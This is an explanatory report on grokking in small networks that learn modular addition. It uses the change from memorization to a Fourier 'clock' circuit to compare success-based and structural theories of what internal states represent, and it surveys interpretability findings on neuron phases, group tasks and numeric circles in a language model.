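# Grokking and what a network's number states mean: success-based and structural theories compared

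## The question, the network and the terms

Grokking is a delayed kind of learning in which a neural network gets all of its training problems right, continues for a long time to get most other problems of the same kind wrong, and then, late in training, learns to answer those correctly too. The best-studied case is a small network that learns modular addition, or addition that wraps round at a fixed number. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed such a network and found that it gives stored answers early in training but later calculates them by turning numbers into angles.

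This change of method bears on an old question in the philosophy of mind about what makes a physical state mean something. The network adds modulo 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Suppose that this is one of its training problems. The network outputs 37 after 2,000 epochs (passes through the training problems) and again after 20,000, but by a different method. Both times, some internal state, a pattern of numbers inside the network, leads to that output. Does the state mean the same thing both times?

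The state might mean "the sum is 37" throughout training. It might mean nothing at epoch 2,000 and acquire a meaning later. Or it might at first mean something else, perhaps only that this is one particular problem from the training list, and later come to mean the sum. Philosophers who tie meaning to success seem bound to disagree with those who tie it to structure about which of these is right.

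### Modular addition

To add two numbers modulo p, add them in the ordinary way, divide by p and keep the remainder. Clock time works like this with p = 12: five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. With p = 113, 100 + 50 comes to 150, and taking away 113 leaves 37. The whole table for p = 5 is small enough to print:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 |
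| 1 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 | **0** |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | **4** | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | **3** | 4 | 0 | 1 | **2** |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | **1** | **2** | 3 |

Each row of the table is the row above it shifted one place to the left, with the number that drops off the left end moved to the right end. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts the size of the table with that of the rule. The table has p² entries, or 12,769 when p = 113, and one shared operation generates them all.

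Suppose two people see only the eight entries in bold. One memorizes them and has no basis for filling in the other seventeen, while the other works out the pattern and can fill in the rest. Both could pass a test on the eight bold entries, so their results on that test alone would not show which of them had worked out the pattern.

### The network and its training

Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind language models. Its input is two numbers and an equals sign. Each number is given as a bare symbol, so the input doesn't indicate that 5 is closer to 6 than to 90. The network replaces each symbol with a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. It then uses the embeddings to compute 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is taken as the network's answer. The numbers it computes along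 the way for a given problem are its activations, and these are the states whose meaning is in question.

The weights are the numbers that determine all these calculations, embeddings included, and training adjusts them. Nanda and colleagues picked 30% of the 12,769 problems, about 3,830, as training pairs and kept the rest as held-out pairs. Accuracy is the share of problems on which the correct answer gets the highest score. Loss is a finer measure, which is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability, and it can keep falling after accuracy has reached 100%. At each step, the training procedure calculates the loss on the training pairs and changes the weights to reduce it. In this report, the checker is whatever compares an answer with the correct one and feeds the result back into training. The researchers also score the held-out pairs, but they don't use those scores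 to change the weights.

Weight decay is an additional training rule that steadily shrinks the weights towards zero. A solution that needs many large weights lasts only if training keeps restoring them because they lower the loss, so the rule favours solutions that do the same job with smaller weights.

### How grokking was found

Researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident while training small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a run. Researchers normally stopped training once a network began to overfit, doing well on its training data and badly on anything new. This run continued, and automatic tests then showed the network correctly answering problems it had not been trained on. The name comes from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who used "grok" to mean understanding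 something so thoroughly that one becomes part of it.

Power, Burda and colleagues reported the result in *Grokking* (2022). Their example is modular division, with half the table used for training. Accuracy on the training pairs rises to almost 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps and stays there. Accuracy on the held-out pairs barely rises above chance before 100,000 steps and reaches about 100% only near one million. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the grokking delay as the ratio of the two times needed to reach high accuracy, which here is about a thousand.

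The curves for Nanda and colleagues' addition network have the same shape, but the gap is much shorter. Training accuracy soon reaches 100%, and held-out accuracy nearly reaches it after around 10,000 epochs. Their set-up has become a standard one. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) still treats modular addition as the canonical grokking task and follows their network design, with p = 97.

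The gap depends a good deal on the settings. Power and colleagues found that the two curves rise closer together with more training data. The evidence on weight decay is mixed. Nanda and colleagues never saw their networks grok without it or some other form of regularization, meaning a method that pushes a network toward simpler solutions. Yet the division run that Power and colleagues displayed used no weight decay, and Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, obtained grokking in a simpler two-layer network with no regularization. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand small networks on a simpler task with strings of ones and zeros. The networks stayed stuck with their memorized answers when weight decay was too low, went straight to the general solution when there was a lot of it, and learned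 nothing when there was too much. So particular settings produce the long plateau between memorizing and generalizing, on which the puzzle about meaning depends.

### Content, vehicle and misrepresentation

The content of a state is what it represents, and it determines when the state is correct. For example, a belief that today is Tuesday is false on a Wednesday because of its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that carries the content, such as ink in a written sentence, firing neurons in a brain, or a pattern of activations in the network. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, treats vehicles as real particulars whose causal interactions explain behaviour. Vehicles can be hard to identify in a brain, but every activation in this network can be inspected.

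Different vehicles can carry the same content, as "4" and "four" do, so a difference in activations between epoch 2,000 and epoch 20,000 does not by itself show that the meaning has changed. Getting the same answer at both epochs does not show that the meaning is the same either, since two people can write down 37 for different reasons. One of them may have copied it.

A state misrepresents when its content does not fit its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Something in the person's brain represents the paper as a cat, so its target is the paper and its content is *cat*. Many philosophers hold that nothing counts as a representation unless it can go wrong in this way.

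At epoch 2,000, the network gives wrong answers to most of its roughly 8,940 held-out problems. Suppose it answers 12 when the correct answer is 90. If the state that produced this answer has the content that the sum is 12, the network has misrepresented the sum. If the state has no content, the output is useless, but nothing inside the network is false. A theory of content should settle which is the case.

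In one sense, the output means 12 whatever happens inside the network, because the researchers assigned that output to the number 12, much as a calculator's makers choose the shapes on its display. That kind of content depends on interpreters. Shea aims to explain content that doesn't depend on interpreters, and the question here is whether the network's states have any.

It is also a more modest question than the one philosophers have so far asked about this example, which is about understanding. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, contrasts a network that stores a look-up table with one that contains a model of modular addition, and observes that the two differ sharply once the trainer withholds many of the pairs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, contrast networks that grok with Ned Block's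 imaginary machine, which passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table. They describe grokking as a change from memorizing by rote to grasping the principle. All of this could be right and the puzzle would remain, because a look-up table may fall well short of understanding and still have entries that are true or false. A telephone directory, for example, understands nothing, but its entries can be wrong, although they get their meaning from people, as the calculator's display does.

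### Two answers, and what would separate them

On a success-based theory, a state's content is the condition under which acting on it succeeds. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, traces the idea to a remark Frank Ramsey made in 1927. If a belief sends someone to the cupboard for biscuits, its content is that there are biscuits in the cupboard, because that is the condition under which the trip succeeds. The network acts by giving an answer, and it succeeds when the answer agrees with the checker. The state that produces the answer 37 succeeds exactly when the two inputs add up to 37, so that is its content. How the network arrives at the state is not part of the definition. Since the network gets all its training pairs right from about epoch 1,400 onward, the theory seems at first to imply that its states have content almost from the start, and that this content is the same at epoch 2,000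 as at epoch 20,000.

On a structural theory, states have content because relations among them mirror relations in what they represent. The usual example is a map, where the distances between marks match the distances between places on the ground. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the view as requiring a match between how mental states are organised and how the world is organised, without which there is no representation. The numbers modulo 113 form a ring, and adding 50 moves every one of them the same distance round it. A store of separate answers need not reflect this structure, whereas at epoch 20,000 the embeddings lie on circles and the network adds by combining angles. On this theory, then, the network's states seem at first to gain content only at the transition, and the state at epoch 2,000 seems to have none, even though it leads to the right answer.

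Structural theories face their own difficulty because structural correspondences are easy to find. Shea considers a theory based on correspondence alone implausibly liberal, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that several different sets of things can share one structure, which leaves open which of them a state is about. For example, Power and colleagues point out that addition modulo 96 and multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 97 are the same task for a network that sees only symbols, because renaming the symbols turns one into the other.

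The two theories are hard to tell apart in ordinary cases, because a good map both resembles the ground and gets people to their destinations. Separating them requires a case in which what one theory counts stays fixed while what the other counts varies. Philosophers have often used imaginary duplicates in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of teleological theories, which base content on functions and so usually on history, tend to accept that two creatures could be physically identical from the skin in and still differ in what their states refer to. In that case, the inner structure stays fixed while the surroundings or the past vary. Grokking provides the reverse case in a real system, because the inner structure changes while success on the training pairs stays at 100%.

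It does so only in part, because success on the held-out pairs also changes, from very low to nearly perfect. A success-based theorist who counts answers across the whole table therefore has an independent reason to date the content late, and disagrees less, or not at all, with the structural theorist. Whether the two disagree then depends on which successes count. One argument for counting the training pairs alone is that only they pass through the checker and shape the weights.

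The two accuracy curves are also a poor guide to when the structure appears. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) distinguishes between fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy, and notes that similar-looking curves can have different causes. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, the circuit that adds angles forms well before held-out accuracy rises. It grows for several thousand epochs while training loss and held-out loss both stay flat, and this period comes closer to a clean test than comparing epoch 2,000 with epoch 20,000.

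## How the network adds after grokking

The grokked network adds numbers by adding angles, as a clock does with hours. A full turn brings the clock's hand back to where it started, so there is no separate step to subtract 12. The network's circles have 113 positions instead of 12, and sums above 112 wrap around in the same way.

Nanda and colleagues recovered this method from the weights of a trained network. The part of the network that carries it out is called the Fourier circuit because it works with the sines and cosines of its angles, the waves that Joseph Fourier's technique uses to build functions.

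### From numbers to angles and back

The embedding of a number a contains the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The cosine and sine are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and the frequency determines the order of the numbers round it. At frequency 1, the numbers run in order from 0 to 112. At frequency 14, each number sits 14 places on from the one before it, so the sequence goes round the circle 14 times before it returns to 0. Because 113 is prime, no two numbers share a place at any frequency from 1 to 112.

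The circuit then has to get from the angles of a and b to the angle of their sum. Adding the two cosines doesn't give the cosine of the sum, but two identities from school trigonometry do:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The embeddings supply every term on the right, but the network has to multiply them. Nanda and colleagues placed this step in the attention layer, which brings information about both numbers together at the equals sign, and in the layer of 512 neurons that follows it.

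Finally, the circuit scores each possible answer c by how closely its angle matches the angle of the sum:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, and the output weights hold them, so this step takes only multiplication by fixed weights and addition. The result is 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113 and lower for every other c. The network does all this at several frequencies at once and adds up the results, giving each frequency k its own weight αₖ:

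score(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

### 100 + 50 on five circles

The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 100 is 1,400 places round a circle of 113, or twelve full turns and 44/113 of another. The number 50 is at 22/113 of a turn. Adding the two gives 66/113, which is also the position of 37, so 37 gets the full score of 1.

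No other number sits there, so one circle would be enough if the network could measure angles perfectly. But the margin is tiny. The wrong answer 45 sits at 65/113, only one place away, and the cosine of 1/113 of a turn is 0.998, so a little noise could put 45 ahead of 37.

A second circle separates 37 from 45 because it arranges the numbers differently. At frequency 35, the sum and 37 are both at 52/113 of a turn, while 45 is at 106/113. The gap of 54/113 is almost half a turn, and its cosine is −0.990. Adding the cosines from both circles gives 37 a score of 2 and 45 a score of about 0.01.

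The table gives all five circles, with places in 113ths of a turn. It weights the circles equally, although their weights in the real network differ somewhat.

| Frequency | Place of 100 | Place of 50 | Place of the sum | Score of 37 | Score of 45 | Score of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44 | 22 | 66 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 110 | 55 | 52 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 32 | 16 | 48 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
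| 42 | 19 | 66 | 85 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | | | | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With equal weights, 53 and 21 tie for the highest total among the wrong answers. Each is close to the correct position on three of the circles but farther from it on the other two, so its total is about half that of 37.

Five circles can be enough for 113 numbers. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that if the frequencies are random, the number required for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. When they trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew at about that rate. Solutions with a single frequency turned up only at the edge of the range of training settings, as one would expect from their poor margins.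 McCracken and colleagues compare the method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders on division by several smaller numbers. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on it, and only the correct answer belongs to all the groups.

### Evidence from the trained network

Nanda and colleagues first broke the embeddings down into frequencies. There are 56 distinct frequencies, since k and 113 − k give mirror images of the same circle. Only six were strongly present, and the later layers made substantial use of five of those. Most neurons specialized in a single frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation across problems.

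The sum appears later in the network, in ten combinations of neuron activations, two for each key frequency. The output weights compute the scores from these combinations. Nanda and colleagues found that cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain between 93% and 98% of the variation in them. These ten values are the natural candidates for a vehicle of the sum, if the network has one, but the match alone doesn't settle whether they represent it. The formula for the scores, with five fitted weights, explains 95% of the variance in all 113 scores over the whole addition table.

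A good fit could still describe something the network doesn't use, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation and measured the loss.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neuron activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only those ten combinations | 5.27 |

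Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73, so without the ten combinations the network does worse than guessing. Removing any single key frequency from the scores also raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not. The reductions in loss are minor, because the loss was already almost zero. They indicate that by this stage the rest of the network adds nothing useful to the answer, and perhaps adds a little noise.

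Other groups have found the same arrangement. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that report circles in networks trained on modular addition and treats the circles as a robust regularity. The evidence is weaker for the middle of the computation than for its two ends. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues described what enters the layer of neurons and what leaves it, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Later researchers disagreed about this step.

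### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks learn modular addition in at least two ways. They named the method described so far the clock. The other, the pizza, starts from the same circles but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average is the point halfway between them, inside the circle:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

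This midpoint lies on a line through the centre, and the angle of the line depends only on a + b. All pairs with the same sum therefore fall on the same line, and the network can read off the answer by finding which thin slice of the disc the midpoint is in. The method needs no multiplication of one input by the other. An absolute value is enough, and neurons can compute one easily. The scores take a slightly different form:

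pizza score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the method's weakness. When a and b sit opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ.

For 100 + 50, the two numbers are 55/113 of a turn apart at frequency 35, which is nearly opposite, so the extra factor is 0.04. In a pizza network with the five frequencies above, the frequency-35 circle, which did most to rule out 45, would thus contribute almost nothing. The total for 37 would drop from 5 to about 3.0, but the other circles would keep it well ahead of the total for 45, which would be about 1.4.

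Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network that added modulo 59 and whose attention was constant, so it always weighted both numbers equally. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula 75%. The network got 32.8% of problems right with only one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention, which they classed as a clock, got 100% with three.

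Later work has cast doubt on the division into two methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) returned to the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In the supposed clock network, the inputs to these neurons filled the same flat disc as in the pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. The pattern recurred across 703 trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, had neurons that kept the two angles separate at this stage, which produces the surface of a ring doughnut instead of a disc.

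This mainly changes the account of the middle of the computation. The inputs still lie on circles, and the final scores still depend on how far c is from a + b. But it now seems doubtful that attention does the multiplying. More probably, the network adds the two points first and the neurons do the rest. However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used a modulus of 59 and trained on 90% of the table, so they did not measure the network with 113 numbers.

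### How neurons combine

Yip and colleagues and, two years later, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explained how neurons get from a sum of two points to the angle of a + b. Each neuron works at one frequency and has a phase φ, which is the angle at which it responds most strongly, up to a sign. Its input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

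This contains only half the angle of the sum. The neuron then applies a non-linear function, ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero. The algebra is simpler if the neuron squares its input instead. Squaring a cosine gives a constant plus a cosine of twice the angle, so for any given a and b the result is proportional to 1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). The neuron passes this on to each answer c through an output weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). In the trained networks, the phase of the output weights is almost exactly twice the phase of the input weights, and the doubling is what makes the method work. Multiplying 1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) by cos(wc + 2φ), and doubling the result to clear the fractions, gives three terms:

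cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)

The first term is the score the network needs, and φ has dropped out of it. The other two still contain φ and are noise. A single neuron therefore adds poorly. But He and colleagues found that the phases of the neurons at each frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so when the network sums the neurons' outputs, the noise terms cancel and the useful terms reinforce each other.

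To test whether squaring is a fair simplification, He and colleagues took a network trained with ReLU and replaced that function without further training. The network still got every answer right with an absolute value or a square, but its accuracy fell to about 4% with a straight line or a cube, which is chance for their modulus of 23. ReLU is half a straight line plus half an absolute value, and the straight-line half cancels across neurons with evenly spread phases. This leaves only the absolute-value half, which is symmetrical like a square.

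Yip and colleagues had reached a similar picture for ReLU itself, in networks with constant attention. They treated the sum over neurons as an approximation to an integral over all phases:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, as in the method taught in school for approximating an area. Researchers confirmed the pattern in 150 further networks and used it to prove limits on the error without running the network on every problem. Such proofs are harder with a description that merely fits the network.

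Even with the phases spread out, every neuron's contribution carries the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2), the same weakness the pizza has. He and colleagues showed that when every frequency is present equally, this factor creates two false peaks in the scores, at 2a and 2b. For 100 + 50, these would be at 87 and 100, each half as high as the true peak at 37. The correct answer still scores highest, and larger weights widen the gap. Their proof describes an ideal case, because it assumes squaring and the full set of frequencies, whereas the network of Nanda and colleagues kept five. Yip and colleagues found that real networks also correct for the weakness by developing weaker circles at twice each key frequency, which help with pairs that sit opposite each other on the main circle.

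### From numbers to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form another group, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the result depends on the order.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the Fourier circuit is a special case of a method that works for every finite group. The network turns each element into a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. It then scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of the product of the matrices for a, b and the inverse of c. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), the score already described.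 In a network trained on the shuffles of five objects, traces from two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The families a network learned varied between training runs.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task but found no sign that it multiplies matrices, except in the simplest case, where the matrix is a single number. They concluded that the neurons instead sort shuffles into sets, such as all those that move the first object to fifth place. A typical neuron doesn't fire if the combined shuffle is in its set and may fire if it isn't, and enough of these neurons together identify one shuffle among the 120. They proved that such a network would also produce scores that correlate with the traces, so the main evidence for matrix multiplication fits both accounts. However,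 replacing ReLU with an absolute value reduced the network's already tiny loss, which their account predicts and the matrix account does not.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) brought the two accounts closer together in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They describe the matrices as rearranging a small set of points that the network has learned, which explains both the matrix patterns and the sets. They turned this description into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. For 45% of their networks on the shuffles of five objects, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The general case therefore remains less well understood than modular addition. Inferring a network's internal process from its outputs is also risky, because two quite different processes can leave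 the same pattern there.

### Circles in a language model

Circular representations of numbers also occur in language models, which learn from text and not from a single addition table. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does not move six places round a circle of months, even though it represents months on one.

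The model adds with circles, but decimal ones, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work by the interpretability company Goodfire, uses 17 as an example. The number 17 sits at 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on the circle of period 5, at 7 on the circle of period 10 and at 17 on the circle of period 100. The model adds on each circle separately, and the results together determine the sum. The circle of period 100 could in principle determine the sum alone, but 16, 17 and 18 lie very close together on it, and the circle of period 2 helps to distinguish them. Several circles are useful here for much the same reason as in the small network.

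In one layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's total, perform most of this computation. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the other neurons in that layer instead, it fell only to 86%. They also moved part of the model's internal state from one problem to another. A state from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to a question about months, and a state from a question about August made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, to a sum. States for 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both correspond to September.

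Some of the evidence is weaker. The researchers could steer the model's answers by changing its position on the circles only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size, and Goodfire describes the resulting story as compelling but incomplete. The study covers one model and does not explain how the model turns 14 into February. The researchers found a circle of months at the word "August", but no such circle at the point where the model does the adding. This bears on structural theories of content, because a structure inside a network can match its subject well and still play no part in a particular calculation about it.

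## How the memorizing network answers, and how the Fourier circuit replaces it

By epoch 1,400, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied answers its training pairs correctly without using the Fourier circuit. Researchers often compare a network in this state to a look-up table. This describes its answers fairly well but its workings less well, and experiments from 2026 suggest that parts of the Fourier circuit may already be present.

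### What a memorizing network gets right

Random guessing would get 1 in 113 held-out pairs right, or about 0.9%. A memorizing network can do worse. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with a single layer of 256 neurons on addition modulo 97 and saved a copy of each one when it first reached 99% accuracy on its training pairs. Over 15 runs, the saved networks got an average of fewer than one of the roughly 6,600 held-out pairs right, while guessing would have got about 68.

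The layout of the addition table probably explains this. Each answer appears only once in every row and column. If 60 + 30 is held out, no training pair that starts with 60 or ends with 30 has the answer 90. A network that has learned which answers go with 60 and which go with 30 will therefore give 90 a low score.

He and colleagues describe a memorizing network that got about 70% of its held-out pairs right without having learned to add. They trained it on 75% of the table for addition modulo 23. It is built to add its two inputs together at the start, so it treats 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 as the same problem. It got a held-out pair right if the swapped version was a training pair, and it failed on all the rest. It also learned the more common problems first. After about 1,000 steps, it had mastered the pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders, which in effect counted twice, while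 its accuracy on pairs that appeared in only one order had dropped to zero. It memorized the single-order pairs later.

Swaroop's networks have separate weights for the first and second numbers, so they lack this built-in symmetry. About 30% of their held-out pairs appeared in the training set with the numbers swapped, and the networks got those held-out pairs wrong too.

### How far it is a look-up table

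The memorizing network's answers share neurons and embeddings, whereas each entry in a look-up table is stored separately and can be changed without affecting the others. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained has 512 neurons for about 3,830 training answers, so the answers have to share neurons. The number 100 appears in about 68 training pairs, and any change to its embedding affects all of them. The network also answers every pair, including those it wasn't trained on, whereas a table can have blanks. Its loss on held-out pairs rises as it memorizes.

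In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) used real look-up tables to simulate grokking, but only as a simplification. They point out that in actual networks, both memorizing and generalizing are learned internal mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues worked out the Fourier circuit neuron by neuron, but not the memorizing mechanism, which they identify mainly as whatever still produces right answers once they remove the circuit's frequencies.

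The saved networks in Swaroop's study contain more structure than is apparent from their answers. For each neuron, Swaroop found the strongest frequency in its weights and the phases of the waves at that frequency, then built a new network from perfect waves with those frequencies and phases. Without further training, the new network got 85% of the held-out pairs right. The same procedure on random weights got only about 1 in 97 right, so the rebuilding alone does not explain the accuracy. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. He et al. take a similar view of their own network, which they describe as a "perturbed Fourier solution" at the end of memorization. By then, its neurons had begun to settle on single frequencies but still had a lot of noise at others.

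These results show that the weights contain much of the information needed for the circuit, but they don't show that the network uses the circuit to add. The rebuilt network gives every wave the same strength and discards everything else. When Swaroop kept the strengths and offsets from the saved networks, accuracy was at most 63%. The method also failed on networks with one other type of neuron, even after they had grokked, because their phases follow a slightly different rule.

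The transformer, a more complicated network, provides evidence against Fourier structure during memorization, because its scores at that stage don't depend on the five frequencies it uses later. However, a test for five frequencies could miss a faint pattern spread over dozens, and the neurons in Swaroop's networks do spread the computation over dozens of frequencies. "Look-up table" is therefore a fair description of which problems a memorizing network gets right, but we can't safely infer that its weights contain no Fourier structure.

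### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Both mechanisms contribute to the same 113 scores, so Nanda and colleagues had to separate their contributions to follow the change from one to the other. They did this by treating the scores as a mixture of waves. Any pattern over the 113 × 113 table is a sum of 12,769 waves, one of which is a constant. The finished circuit uses only 20 of the others, four for each of its five key frequencies. A memorized list has no regular pattern, so it should spread over all the waves, much as static on a radio contains every pitch.

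Restricted loss is the network's loss when only those 20 waves and the constant remain in the scores. This isolates the circuit, so the loss is low once the circuit can answer correctly by itself.

Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after researchers remove only the key frequencies. It measures how well the network can answer those pairs by memorization, without the Fourier circuit, so a high excluded loss means the answers depend on the circuit.

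Both measures require knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, so researchers can calculate them only in hindsight, from copies of the network saved during training.

### The three phases

Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide training into three phases.

| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
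| Held-out loss | high | flat and high | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |

During memorization, training loss and excluded loss fall together. The network is learning its answers by means that do not involve the key frequencies.

During circuit formation, the network changes in ways that the usual loss curves don't reveal. Excluded loss rises, which means that removing the key frequencies now damages training answers that it would earlier have left intact. Restricted loss begins to fall, and the weights gradually shrink.

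During cleanup, the weights shrink sharply, and the embeddings and output weights concentrate on far fewer frequencies. The network begins to get held-out pairs right only during this phase.

The jump in held-out accuracy therefore comes at the end of the process, when the network loses its memorized answers. For about 8,000 epochs before that, it gets the training pairs right and most of the others wrong, while the source of its right answers shifts from memory to calculation. The ability to generalize is also present before held-out accuracy jumps. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the scores, the network became more accurate during training than it was with all its frequencies.

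The Fourier circuit replaces memorization gradually, and for much of the middle phase both mechanisms contribute to the same answer. The dates mark where the curves bend in one run. In four other runs, memorization also ended at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

### Why held-out accuracy lags behind the circuit

The simulation by Varma and colleagues shows how a network can contain a working circuit and still get held-out pairs wrong. It combines two tables. One stands for the circuit and lists the right answer to every pair. The other stands for memory and lists right answers to the training pairs but wrong answers to the held-out pairs. Each table adds points to the answer that it lists. If the circuit adds G points and memory adds M, the scores are:

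| | Correct answer | Highest-scoring wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training pair | G + M | 0 |
| Held-out pair | G | M |

The simulated network gets training pairs right whatever the balance between G and M, but it gets held-out pairs right only when G is greater than M. Suppose M stays at 10 while G grows from 0 to 9. Held-out accuracy stays at zero throughout, even though the circuit's share of the score on training pairs rises from zero to nearly half. If G then grows a little more, or M shrinks a little, held-out accuracy jumps to 100%. In a real network, the memorized scores differ from pair to pair, so the change takes longer.

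### Why the circuit wins

Training continues to change the network after it reaches 100% accuracy, because the network can always lower its loss by giving the correct answer a higher score. This usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes.

Varma and colleagues explain the replacement by efficiency. They call a mechanism efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. When two mechanisms both answer the training pairs correctly, strengthening the more efficient one raises the scores more and adds less to the weight penalty. Training therefore strengthens it and weakens the other, even though the loss on the training pairs hardly changes. The Fourier circuit grows because it answers the training pairs with smaller weights. Its success on the held-out pairs is a by-product, since they play no part in training.

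The explanation also requires the network to learn the circuit more slowly than it memorizes, since otherwise there would be no memorizing phase. Varma and colleagues tested both conditions in their simulation. When they made the circuit less efficient than memorization, it never grew, and held-out loss stayed high. When they made the two equally quick to learn, held-out loss fell along with training loss.

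Varma and colleagues argue that the circuit's efficiency relative to memorization depends on the number of training pairs. Memorizing each additional pair takes more weight, while the circuit already answers it correctly. Memorization should therefore need less weight than the circuit for a very small training set and more for a large one, with a critical size in between. The results from Nanda and colleagues fit this. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the table had not grokked after 40,000 epochs, those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalized without a delay. Varma and colleagues also predicted, and then confirmed, that a grokked network would lose its ability to generalize if it continued training on too few pairs.

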